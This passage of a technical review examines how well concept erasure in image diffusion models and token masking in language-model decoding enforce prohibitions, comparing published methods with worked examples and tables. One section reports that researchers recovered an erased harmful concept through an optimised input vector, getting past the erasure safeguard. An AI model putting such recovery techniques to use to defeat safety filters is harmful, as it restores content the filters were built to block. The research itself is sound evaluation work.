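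| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual terms | 9.2% | 50.63% | 18.36 | 65.00% |

Avoidance hardly changed as more concepts were erased, but MACE's accuracy on retained objects fell by 42 percentage points. FID did not reflect any of this loss. The researchers had deliberately computed FID on the captions least related to the erased concepts, where they expected the least damage.

Erasing ten celebrities did almost as much harm to the retained objects as erasing ten more objects. It did much less harm to other celebrities, whose recognition rate fell from 83.87% to 81.62%. The pattern was stronger with twenty of each, where adding the celebrities to the list lowered the score for retained objects by 21 points and for retained celebrities by 4. Tu and colleagues call this interference across domains but don't isolate its cause. The merging step may be one cause, because it has to fit the add-ons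 for celebrities and for objects into the same matrix.

Methods designed to erase one concept at a time performed even worse on the longest list. A version of Erased Stable Diffusion made every erased celebrity unrecognisable, but the classifier also recognised only 0.5% of its pictures of celebrities it was not meant to erase.

### Why broad categories suffer

Erasing many members of a category can damage the model's general concept of that category. In sample images from Tu and colleagues, the model gradually lost the ability to draw an ordinary person as more celebrities were erased.

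In a simplified linear model, erasing more concepts removes more of what they share. Suppose the model represents each bird species as a shared "bird" part plus an equally strong part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The smallest edit that removes the model's response to n species leaves 1/(1 + n) of the shared part's squared length. Erasing one species therefore leaves half of it, and erasing nine leaves a tenth. Even if the shared part's squared length is only a tenth of that of each species' own part, erasing nine species removes almost half of it. Although a real network isn't linear throughout, MACE edits matrices, which are linear.

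The remedy from Tu and colleagues is to group the erased concepts under broader ones and protect each broader concept. Software clusters the list by similarity, and a language model names each group, for example "bird" for jays, macaws and bald eagles. Each group then shares one add-on. For an input h, the edited layer computes

W·h + A·(B·h)

where W is the original matrix and A and B form the add-on. The researchers choose B so that B·h is close to zero for descriptions of the broader concept, then freeze it and train only A. Whatever A learns, the layer's output for "bird" should stay almost the same. In the simplified model, the shared part survives intact and each erased species keeps that half of its representation, so a request for a macaw might produce a generic bird.

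On the longest list, the hierarchical method kept 65.00% of retained objects recognisable, compared with 50.63% for MACE, and it also erased objects more thoroughly. Most of the improvement in preservation came from the choice of B. Average accuracy on retained concepts fell only from 72.94% to 72.50% when concepts were no longer grouped and each had its own add-on, but it fell to 67.81% when an ordinary B also replaced the special one. Grouping mainly saved storage, cutting the add-ons' size from 28.5 to 7.1 megabytes.

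With this method, object accuracy still fell 28 points between the shortest list of erased concepts and the longest. Tu and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the erased concepts have little in common.

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a whole set of benign concepts. It allows changes only in directions along which the word vectors of those concepts have almost no component. This protects the chosen concepts more strictly than a penalty does, but each protected direction leaves fewer directions for erasures. Word vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so long lists of erased and protected concepts eventually compete for them.

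### A limit from overlapping concepts

Wang and colleagues argue that any method must do some damage. They record the activation that each prompt produces in a middle layer of the network, halfway through sampling. A concept's region is the set of activations for prompts whose pictures show that concept. They slightly enlarge all the regions, then define the entanglement coefficient κ as the fraction of the erased concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.

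Suppose that after erasure, no prompt produces the concept with a probability above ε. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where L is the most that the probability of seeing the concept can change per unit of movement in the activation. The proof has two steps. To cut that probability from 1 to ε, an edit must move the concept's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the shared region then move as well, and if they make up at least a fraction κ of all such prompts, the average movement is at least the stated amount. So if κ is above zero, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't go together.

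The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- A limit L exists and holds across both the original and the edited model. Hundreds of pairs of prompts in the original model were consistent with a value of 0.174.
- Successful erasure moves every activation in the concept's region by some minimum distance, and this also applies just outside the region. Six methods that erased "horse" all moved its activations, by about 6 to 16 units on average.
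- Prompts for other concepts land in the shared region with a probability of at least κ.

The last assumption, which appears only in the appendix, is hard to accept as written. The theorem's average weights all other concepts equally, but only seven of the other 64 concepts in the experiments count as neighbours of "horse". If the rest barely overlap with it, as Wang and colleagues report, at most 11% of the other prompts can land in the shared region. The estimated κ for "horse" is 0.81, so the assumption would require 81% of them to land there. The bound is more plausible for close neighbours alone.

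The bound also limits how far activations move inside the network, which isn't the same as limiting damage to pictures. With ε at 5% and L at 0.174, the bound is 4.9 units for "dog" and 1.5 for "castle". The activation for "donkey" could move that far and the model could still draw a good donkey.

### Castles and dogs

To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues compared 50 activations of each concept with those of its neighbours. They counted an activation as shared if it was as close to some neighbour's activation as two activations of the same concept typically are. The estimate was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". They then erased each concept with STEREO, which searches for inputs that revive the concept and suppresses those too.

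| | Castle | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated overlap κ | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Movement of neighbours' activations | 75.9 | 257.0 |
| Neighbours still recognised, relative to the original model | 31.96% | 1.81% |
| Wider set of retained concepts, relative to the original model | 55% | 6% |

STEREO removed both concepts from all pictures whose prompts named them, so the strength of direct erasure doesn't explain the difference. (The movements come from another layer, measured in another way, and aren't comparable with the bounds of 1.5 and 4.9.)

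The 1.81% makes the collateral damage look worse than it is, because some of the neighbours tested should be erased. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which a prohibition on dogs should remove. But the neighbours of "castle" included palaces and cathedrals, which should stay.

The last row is better evidence. For "dog", it also covers foxes, coyotes, jackals, dingoes, hyenas and three unrelated concepts. If STEREO had removed only the five kinds of dog, about 60% of the original accuracy would have remained, but only 6% did. So STEREO did damage concepts it should have kept, although the neighbour score exaggerates how much.

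The estimate for "castle" also depends on when the activations are recorded during sampling. It was 0.77 after ten of the 50 steps, 0.27 after 25 and 0.20 after 40. In another test, with five other targets and four methods, average neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. Overlap seems to matter, but usually less than the contrast between castles and dogs suggests.

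None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% erasure and above 80% neighbour preservation across the five main targets. Each run erased a single concept, so the experiments don't measure how this trade-off changes when several are erased. It could ease if the list includes "dog" and all its breeds, since the breeds would no longer need to be preserved, or worsen if the list adds an unrelated concept with its own neighbours to preserve.

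### Erasing Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob together

The trade-off also appears when a method edits the network's internal signals during sampling instead of its weights. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduces one such method, CARE, which builds on an earlier one, AdaVD. In the attention layers, each word contributes a value vector that carries visual content into the image. AdaVD removes the part of this vector that points along the forbidden concept's vector, t. But if the forbidden concept is Snoopy, t also contains features that other cartoon characters share.

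CARE records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, six by default, and gives less weight to the directions they use heavily. Suppose Snoopy's vector t is (1, 1), where the first coordinate is shared with the kept concepts and the second belongs to Snoopy alone. At full strength, AdaVD turns a kept vector (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). With typical settings, CARE turns it into (0.9, −0.3), which is closer to the original. But CARE also leaves (0.6, −0.2) of Snoopy's vector, which AdaVD reduces to zero.

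Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob together, then tested how well Pikachu, a dog and a legislator were preserved. For the erased characters, the table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the pictures match the character's name, so lower means stronger erasure. For the other three concepts, it gives FID, where lower means better preservation.

| | Original model | AdaVD | CARE |
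|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP score | 28.51 | 19.39 | 19.45 |
| Mickey, CLIP score | 26.57 | 19.73 | 22.56 |
| Spongebob, CLIP score | 27.43 | 20.34 | 18.40 |
| Pikachu, FID | – | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| Dog, FID | – | 2.79 | 2.27 |
| Legislator, FID | – | 7.26 | 5.55 |

CARE preserved the dog and the legislator better than AdaVD did and erased Spongebob more strongly, but it lowered Mickey's score by only 4.0 points, compared with 6.8 for AdaVD. Mickey's score was almost the same, 22.55, when CARE erased only Snoopy and Mickey, so adding Spongebob didn't weaken Mickey's erasure. Upman and colleagues didn't erase Mickey alone, so their results don't show whether joint erasure caused the weakness. The kept concepts may instead have protected too much of Mickey. In a separate test on Bruce Lee, choosing kept concepts that resembled the target weakened the erasure, raising the target's score from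 17.19 to 22.88.

The more detailed results also raise some doubt about how well FID measures preservation. In a test where CARE should have erased only Snoopy, Spongebob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, even though an FID of 7.42 suggested little change. Under AdaVD, Spongebob's CLIP score was 27.25.

### Side effects on related concepts

Some of the damage shows up only with more varied prompts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests six erasure methods, including MACE and Erased Stable Diffusion, on 79 everyday objects, each with 63 variants such as "red car" or "small wooden car". It uses image classifiers and question-answering models to check the pictures.

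The original model recognisably drew 92% of the concepts that erasure was meant to leave intact. After erasure, the figure fell to between 53% and 67%, and concepts close to the erased one suffered most. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

Erasure was also too narrow. After the researchers erased "vehicle", 92% to 95% of pictures from prompts for particular vehicles still showed one, compared with 96% before. Erasing many celebrities, by contrast, can damage the broader concept "person". Under the target distribution, a ban on vehicles would exclude every car, and a ban on some celebrities would keep all other people in the same relative proportions.

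Erasure also moved attributes from one object to another. Given a prompt such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", the original model also gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures. After the first object was erased, this happened in 52% to 61% of pictures. A couch detector would count many of these pictures as successful erasures.

Saha and colleagues also compared two ways of erasing a list of variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing them one after another suppressed couches more effectively than erasing them all at once. Erasing them all at once left couches in the pictures even when the list contained all 63 variants. Exact prohibitions give the same result either way. The comparison measured only how well each method suppressed couches, so the more effective method may have done more damage elsewhere.

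### Adding negative guidance to an erased model

Erasure can make negative guidance ineffective, so a developer who combines them may not gain a second safeguard. Negative guidance relies on the model's response to the forbidden words, and erasure changes that response. If training makes the score for "nudity" equal to the ordinary score, the difference between them is zero and guidance subtracts nothing.

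With Erased Stable Diffusion, the effect could even reverse. A perfectly trained model's score for the forbidden prompt differs from its ordinary score by −η · (s_c(x) − s(x)). Subtracting λ times this difference gives

s(x) + λη · (s_c(x) − s(x))

which steers the sample towards the forbidden concept.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) measures how such guidance interacts with a different erasure method, DUO, which trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images. Shin, Na and colleagues made four versions of the model, from strongly to lightly erased, and added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that produced a safe image.

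| Task and strength of erasure | DUO alone | With Safe Latent Diffusion | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, strongest | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Nudity, strong | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% |
| Nudity, light | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| Nudity, lightest | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% |
| Violence, strongest | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Violence, strong | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Violence, light | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
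| Violence, lightest | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

For nudity, guidance usually added little, and in two cases SAFREE lowered the success rate. With only 95 nudity prompts, the larger drop was eight pictures. For violence, guidance still worked well on the lightly erased models, roughly tripling the lowest success rate, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Shin and colleagues didn't run the same guidance on the original model, so the results don't show exactly how much erasure weakened the guidance.

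The concept was still in the weights. The researchers searched for an input vector that made the erased model reproduce harmful pictures, and used it in place of the negative words. This raised Safe Latent Diffusion's success rate on the lightly erased nudity model from 71.6% to 98.9% of prompts.

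## Does blocking forbidden tokens preserve a language model's distribution?

Software can enforce prohibitions on a language model by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step and rescaling the rest. This method, called local masking, is the usual way to keep text within a required format or free of banned words. It removes the forbidden text but can leave the allowed text in the wrong proportions. For example, when Li and colleagues blocked an obsolete PyTorch function, the model produced an unsuitable one instead.

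If the output is a single token, local masking gives exactly the target distribution. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, presents the rescaling as an improvement on setting the banned logits to minus infinity. But the two procedures give identical probabilities, because the softmax already rescales the remaining ones. The small differences between them in Lee's tests on Korean questions, such as 4.97 against 4.93 out of 5 for the largest model, must have another cause, such as chance.

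The errors begin when a text has more than one token.

### Three allowed strings

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only strings with exactly one 1 are allowed. The model gives every string a probability of 1/8, so each of the three allowed strings should have a probability of 1/3 once the others are excluded.

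Under local masking, the first digit can be 0 or 1, so each value keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the second digit can be 0 or 1, and the third then has only one allowed value. After a 1, both remaining digits must be 0, so the string 100 has probability 1/2.

| String | Original model | Probability of the allowed digits at each step | Local masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
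| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The third column explains the error. Each time the software rescales, it divides by the total probability of the tokens it has kept. Over a whole text x of T tokens, this gives

masked(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ ⋯ m_T)

where m_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, base their correction on this identity. The target distribution divides every allowed text by the same number, Z, but masking divides each text by a number of its own. A text that narrowly avoids a prohibition at several steps has a small divisor, so masking makes it more common than it should be.

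### The missing factor

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that the sampler should use instead. For a possible next token v,

P(v | prefix, allowed) = p(v | prefix) · P(allowed | prefix, v) / P(allowed | prefix)

"Allowed" means that the finished text breaks no prohibition. The denominator is the same for every v, so the sampler only needs to multiply each token's ordinary probability by P(allowed | prefix, v) and rescale. This factor is the probability that the original model, sampled without restrictions after v, would finish without a violation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls it future validity. It has the same role as 1 − p(c|x) in a diffusion model.

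In the three-string example, two of the four strings that start with 0 are allowed, so the future validity of 0 is 1/2. Only one of the four that start with 1 is allowed, so the future validity of 1 is 1/4. The sampler should therefore choose 0 twice as often as 1. If it chooses 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, each of the three allowed strings has probability 1/3.

Local masking treats every allowed token as if its future validity were 1. Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the right probabilities at a step exactly when all the allowed tokens have the same future validity. In their tests with the language model Qwen3-8B and sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON, a common format for structured data, the total variation distance between masking's distribution and the target was 0.17 to 0.68. For sequences of 16 balanced brackets, it was 0.996, close to the maximum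 of 1. The bracket test is an extreme case because the model would write a valid sequence unaided only about once in ten million attempts.

Calculating future validity exactly means adding up the probabilities of all allowed endings. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this sum can be as hard to compute as counting the solutions of a k-SAT formula, even when the only requirement is that the text has a fixed length.

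### Why a longer list can make the error worse

Each new prohibition removes some endings, usually more after some openings than after others. Suppose a model starts with A or B, with equal probability, and then writes ten letters, each H or T with equal probability. A user adds prohibitions one at a time. The first forbids H as the first letter after A, the second forbids H as the second letter after A, and so on. Texts that start with B are always allowed.

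| Prohibitions | Texts starting with A, target | Texts starting with A, local masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

With ten prohibitions, only one text starting with A is still allowed. The original model would write it once in 2,048 attempts, but local masking produces it half the time. The mask doesn't block A because an allowed ending always exists. By the time the prohibitions take effect, the sampler can no longer change the first letter.

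The length of the list alone doesn't predict the error, though. If the same ten prohibitions also applied after B, both openings would have a future validity of 1/1,024, and masking would be exact.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, found a similar pattern with a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They drew 10,000 samples for each list of forbidden strings and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target. With nothing forbidden, it was 0.0014, which is sampling noise. Under local masking, forbidding AAA raised it to 0.0075. Forbidding AAA and CCC gave 0.0155, but forbidding AAA and AAC gave 0.0429, because AAB was then the only allowed string beginning with AA.

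### How improbable texts take over

The distortion is most severe when the model strongly prefers a forbidden ending. In another example from Melcer and colleagues, a model writes two letters, each A or B, and the string AA is forbidden. If the model gives all four strings equal probability, AB should have a probability of 1/3 once AA is excluded, but masking gives it 1/2. If the model instead writes B after an A only once in 10,000 times, the target probability of AB falls to about 0.01%. Masking still gives it 1/2, because half the texts start with A and B is then the only letter allowed. The effect compounds in long texts, where masking can repeatedly force the sampler to choose an unlikely token.

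Ye and colleagues use a similar construction to prove their Theorem 2.1, which relates the bias to p_b, the probability that the original model gives to texts outside the allowed set. For any value of p_b, the theorem states, there is a model and an allowed set for which

KL(target ‖ masked) ≥ Ω(ln(1 / (1 − p_b)))

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". In the proof, a model generates two tokens and starts with v₂ with probability p_b. It then nearly always generates a second v₂, which is forbidden. Masking turns all of these texts into v₂v₁, which the unmasked model almost never generates. If p_b is 0.9, nine out of ten masked samples are v₂v₁, although the target probability of v₂v₁ is close to zero. The divergence is then about ln 10, or 2.3.

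The theorem shows only that a bad case exists for each p_b, although Ye and colleagues call the bias universal. In the example where ten prohibitions apply equally after A and B, p_b is 99.9% and the bias is zero.

The identity for masked probabilities also limits how far masking can be from the target distribution. The divisor m₁ · m₂ ⋯ m_T is never greater than 1, so masking gives every allowed text at least p(x), which is Z times its target probability. The KL divergence is therefore at most ln(1/Z), or ln(1/(1 − p_b)), and the total variation distance is at most p_b. If only 1% of the model's unmasked samples would violate the prohibitions, local masking is within 0.01 of the target in total variation distance. A text can still become far more common than it should be, but all such gains together make up at most 1% of the samples. Masking is therefore a good approximation when violations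 are rare, and becomes risky when the unmasked model would often produce forbidden text.

### Learning from failed texts

In 2024 Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), which estimates future validity from the sampler's failures. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds invalid prefixes. When AA fails in the two-letter example, ASAp removes that string's probability from the estimates. The estimated future validity of A drops from 1 to 1/2, so the next attempt starts with A with probability 1/3.

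The method has two versions, which helps explain why researchers report such different results for it. The version that Melcer and colleagues describe restarts from the beginning after every failure and returns the first text that passes. This is equivalent to rejection sampling that never repeats a failure, and each text it returns follows the target distribution exactly. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the sampler continues from the current prefix and applies what it has learned only to later samples, so the first samples are as biased as those from masking.

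Starting again after each violation can take a lot of computation. If each token has a 2% chance of causing a violation, only one text in 57 reaches 200 tokens without one. Remembering past failures helps little when a text can break the rules in countless ways.

Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD) goes back only part of the way after a violation. It updates the probabilities as ASAp does, then checks the failed text token by token from the beginning. It keeps each token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, capped at 1. At the first token it rejects, it picks a replacement and continues from there. Most tokens far from the violation barely change in probability, so AprAD usually keeps most of the text.

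In the two-letter example with equal probabilities, a failure at AA lowers the probability of starting with A from 1/2 to 1/3. AprAD then keeps the first A two thirds of the time and otherwise changes it to B. This gives AB a total probability of 41.7%, compared with 50% under masking and 33.3% in the target. The remaining error comes from runs that wrote AB without drawing the forbidden letter, because AprAD never resamples their first A. When B is rare after A, AprAD gives AB a probability of 0.015%, which is close to the target's 0.01% and far below masking's 50%.

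The simulated three-letter model gave similar results. The middle columns show the KL divergence from the target, and the last two show the number of model calls per output token.

| Forbidden strings | Local masking | AprAD | ASAp | Calls, AprAD | Calls, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, AAC | 0.0429 | 0.0157 | 0.0012 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| AAA, AAB, ABA, BAA | 0.0504 | 0.0224 | 0.0013 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
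| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.3836 | 0.1540 | 0.0014 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA, BAA | 0.1771 | 0.0521 | 0.0000 | 2.14 | 3.64 |

AprAD removed between 56% and 71% of the divergence from the target distribution that masking caused. ASAp matched the target on every list with little extra computation, but the texts in this test were only three letters long.

### Writing without a vowel

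Melcer and colleagues also tested real prohibitions. They asked the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct to do five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, each time without using one particular vowel, for a total of 25 prompts per method. Human raters scored each text's quality from 1 to 5. They also scored from 1 to 3 whether it followed the intent of the rule by choosing suitable words, rather than by dropping letters or replacing them with foreign ones. Any text that contained the forbidden vowel automatically got a 1 for intent.

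| Method | Quality | Follows the intent | Model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Local masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

With local masking, the model often started words it couldn't finish. When it had to explain how to tie a tie without using the letter "I", it gave the fabric's measurements in "unches". In other texts, it used Cyrillic letters that look like the forbidden Latin ones. ASAp usually reached the limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words. For the tie instructions, it produced only "To create".

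The ratings are only indirect evidence of fidelity. The model may well assign a higher probability to a misspelling or a Cyrillic letter than to 200 tokens of natural English without an E. If so, the exact target, which is the original distribution with the forbidden texts removed, would also contain many texts with these workarounds. The raters wanted good writing that follows the rule, which isn't always the same as that target. The sample was also small, and only one person rated each text.

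In a second test, Melcer and colleagues forbade calls to functions that don't exist, a common mistake in code written by language models. They used StarCoder2, a code model with 15 billion parameters, on a set of practical programming tasks. On the 233 tasks where the methods gave different results, 21.4% of the programs worked when nothing was blocked, 22.1% with local masking, 25.9% with AprAD and 26.1% with ASAp. Masking reduced the number of undefined names but hardly increased the share of programs that worked, which suggests that it often replaced an invented function with an unsuitable real one. AprAD needed 8% more model calls than generation without blocking, and ASAp needed 56% more.

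### Backtracking before a failure

AdapTrack, the method of Li and colleagues, also goes back to earlier tokens, but it can do so before a violation occurs. At each new prefix, it adds up the probability of all forbidden next tokens. If the total is large, the prefix was probably a bad choice. The method lowers its estimate of how likely the prefix is to lead to valid output, recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens, and keeps each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one.

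In the PyTorch example, the model starts with "matrix" 60.46% of the time. Once AdapTrack finds that the obsolete function accounts for nearly all the probability after "matrix_", it lowers the probability of "matrix" to 0.55%. The sampler then keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise tries another opening, such as the one leading to the valid replacement.

This removes AprAD's flaw in the two-letter example. After writing an A, AdapTrack accounts for the fact that half of what could follow is forbidden, whichever letter it would have drawn next. It keeps the A two thirds of the time, so AB gets a probability of 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3.

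But it isn't always exact. Li and colleagues prove that texts already explored during sampling keep their correct ratios. However, the sampler returns the first text it completes, and at that point it still treats unexplored openings as if all their endings were allowed. Across all possible runs of the algorithm in the three-string example, 100 has a probability of 27.8%, and 001 and 010 have 36.1% each. The error is a third as large as masking's and in the opposite direction.

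To compare distributions, Li and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with required grammars. They could calculate the KL divergence only up to an unknown constant, which is the same for every method on a given problem. Averaged over these problems and one small artificial one, the results were 11.46 for local masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. AdapTrack's divergence from the target was therefore about 1.5 lower than masking's, but its absolute size is unknown.

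The largest practical gain came on a test of 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, that moved to longer names in its second version. The models tended to write the old names. When the software allowed only names that exist in the new version, DeepSeek Coder's first answer was correct 11.0% of the time with local masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code, StarCoder2's rate rose from 29.8% to 41.4%. AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking when the old names were valid and about 60% more often when they weren't. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

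These tests used type rules, grammars and lists of valid names. A list of valid names prohibits everything else, including the obsolete names, but none of the tests gave the sampler a list of separately banned items.

### Weighting masked texts

Another kind of correction samples texts with masking and then compensates for the error. Masking divides p(x) by m₁ · m₂ ⋯ m_T, so accepting each masked text with a probability equal to that product cancels the division, and the accepted texts follow the target distribution. DISC, a method by Ye and colleagues, is based on this idea. In the three-string example, it accepts 100 a quarter of the time and the other two strings half the time, which makes all three equally common among the accepted strings.

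DISC accepts an attempt with average probability Z, so without a limit on attempts it needs an average of 1/Z, the same number as plain rejection sampling. Its advantage is that every attempt yields an allowed text. After a fixed number of rejections, DISC can draw the same number of new texts and choose one with probability proportional to its weight, but this only approximates the correct distribution.

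With a limit of four attempts, DISC raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.640 on a document-retrieval task in which the model had to produce one of about 5.9 million valid Wikipedia titles. Ye and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers, not their distribution, and every test required the model to produce an item from an allowed list.

A sampler can apply the same correction during generation by using weighted particles. Each particle is a partial text generated with local masking, and the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by m_t after each token. But the weight falls only when the text reaches a prohibition. In the example with ten prohibitions after A, a text that starts with A has the same weight as one that starts with B until the A text reaches the first forbidden H. If prohibitions take effect late in a text, resampling may already have removed the texts that the sampler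 should have kept.

### Estimating what lies ahead

The sampler wastes less computation on particles if it can estimate in advance how likely each partial text is to end up allowed. Dang and colleagues do this with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, which they train to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of internal states, so software can add up the probabilities of all its possible endings exactly. They express the rules as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and combine it with the hidden Markov model. This gives an estimate of the probability that each next token will lead to an allowed text of the required length. Particle weights then correct for the differences between the hidden Markov model and the language model.

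They also tested a version without the hidden Markov model that needs less computation. It only blocks tokens that leave no valid ending within the length limit. Ordinary masking can reach that limit before the output is valid, for example with brackets still open. When Llama-3.1-8B had to write function calls in JSON, masking with 16 particles produced valid output 95.4% of the time, while both new methods always produced valid output.

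The gains in accuracy were modest. The table shows how often database queries gave the right result.

| Method | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Length-aware masking | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With a single particle, nothing corrects the simple model's mistakes, and the most elaborate method did worst. On function calls, local masking slowed generation by 8%, length-aware masking by 10%, and the hidden Markov model by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on its size. Dang and colleagues treated rejection sampling as the correct distribution and showed that their methods approached its accuracy faster than masking did. Two samplers can be equally accurate and still produce different texts, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of distributions. The tests covered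 only required formats or keywords, but the method could also handle banned phrases, because an automaton can express a list of them.

Nie and colleagues show how accurate such estimates need to be. If every estimate of future validity is within δ of the true value, and the average future validity of the allowed tokens is Φ, the total variation distance at that step is at most

δ / (Φ − δ)

provided δ is smaller than Φ. An error of 0.001 is harmless when Φ is 0.5, since the limit is then 0.002. When Φ is 0.01, the limit is 0.11, and when Φ is 0.001 there is no guarantee at all. Each added prohibition can only lower the future validity of a token, so a longer list generally needs more precise estimates.

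Estimates that take little compute can therefore work poorly. Nie and colleagues tried looking one token ahead, which slowed generation by less than 1%. In one test with balanced brackets, this reduced the distance from the target from 0.418 to 0.359, while an exact calculation reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, looking one token ahead increased the error. With up to 2,000 valid JSON strings, the exact calculation removed the error completely, but it has to go through all of those strings.

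*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHIM, a method that learns the estimate from examples. Masking software for grammars already tracks the text's position in the grammar, such as inside an open bracket or halfway through a keyword. For each grammar, the researchers generate 1,000 texts without masking and record whether each one is valid. They train a small classifier to predict whether a text will be valid from its position in the grammar and the next token, then add the logarithm of that prediction to the token's logit. Training takes at most five minutes.

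On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the average KL divergence was 0.165 for local masking, 0.351 for ASAp and 0.038 for SHIM with the simpler of two classifiers that used all this information. Generating a text took 3.0 seconds with masking, 16.6 with ASAp and 2.5 with SHIM. SHIM may have been fastest because better early choices led to shorter texts. On four database queries, SHIM was closer to the target than masking on three and further away on the fourth. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one text with the full database grammar.

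The divergences cover only valid texts that the original model produced within 1,000 attempts, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. They measure how well common valid texts keep their proportions but leave out most of the improbable texts that masking makes too likely, so masking's real error could be larger than 0.165.

SHIM includes no tests on prohibitions. A strict list would also make the classifier harder to train, because training requires examples of texts that pass. If only one unrestricted text in 10,000 satisfied the whole list, a training set of 1,000 such texts would probably contain no passing examples.

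## What happens when a language model must avoid many phrases or traits at once?

Researchers have tested most corrections for local masking on grammars or a handful of forbidden strings. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used lists of up to 8,000 banned patterns to target "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. They generated 2,000 stories with Gemma-3-12B and compared the word counts with those of human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's stories as in the human writing. The software then compiled the most overused words and phrases into a list of prohibitions.

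### Banning the first token

The simplest way to enforce such a list is token banning, which lowers a token's logit so far that the sampler practically never picks it. But many words and nearly all phrases take several tokens. In an example from Paech and colleagues, "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token to block "catatonic" also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. Likewise, banning the first token of "voice barely above a whisper" stops the model from writing "voice" in any sentence.

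Token banning therefore forbids far more than the user listed. The target distribution allows a story about a cat, but this sampler can't write one. Blocking only "atonic" would forbid the right texts, but that is local masking, which introduces bias.

### Going back to the start of the phrase

The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then goes back:

1. It generates text as usual, stores the probabilities at each step, and checks the text for banned patterns.
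2. When it finds one, it returns to the pattern's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a ban strength between 0 and 1.
4. It drops tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one, rescales the rest, and draws again.
5. If it draws the same token again, it lets the phrase through and ignores that violation from then on.

A ban strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100, and a strength of 0.4 divides it by 10,000. Full strength divides it by ten billion, which is effectively a hard ban.

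Paech and colleagues illustrate the last step with a user who bans "tapestry" at a strength of 0.2 and then asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". The sampler drops any token with less than a tenth of the top probability, so only "Tapestry" remains and the sampler picks it despite the ban. At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001, a fifth of the probability of "Mural".

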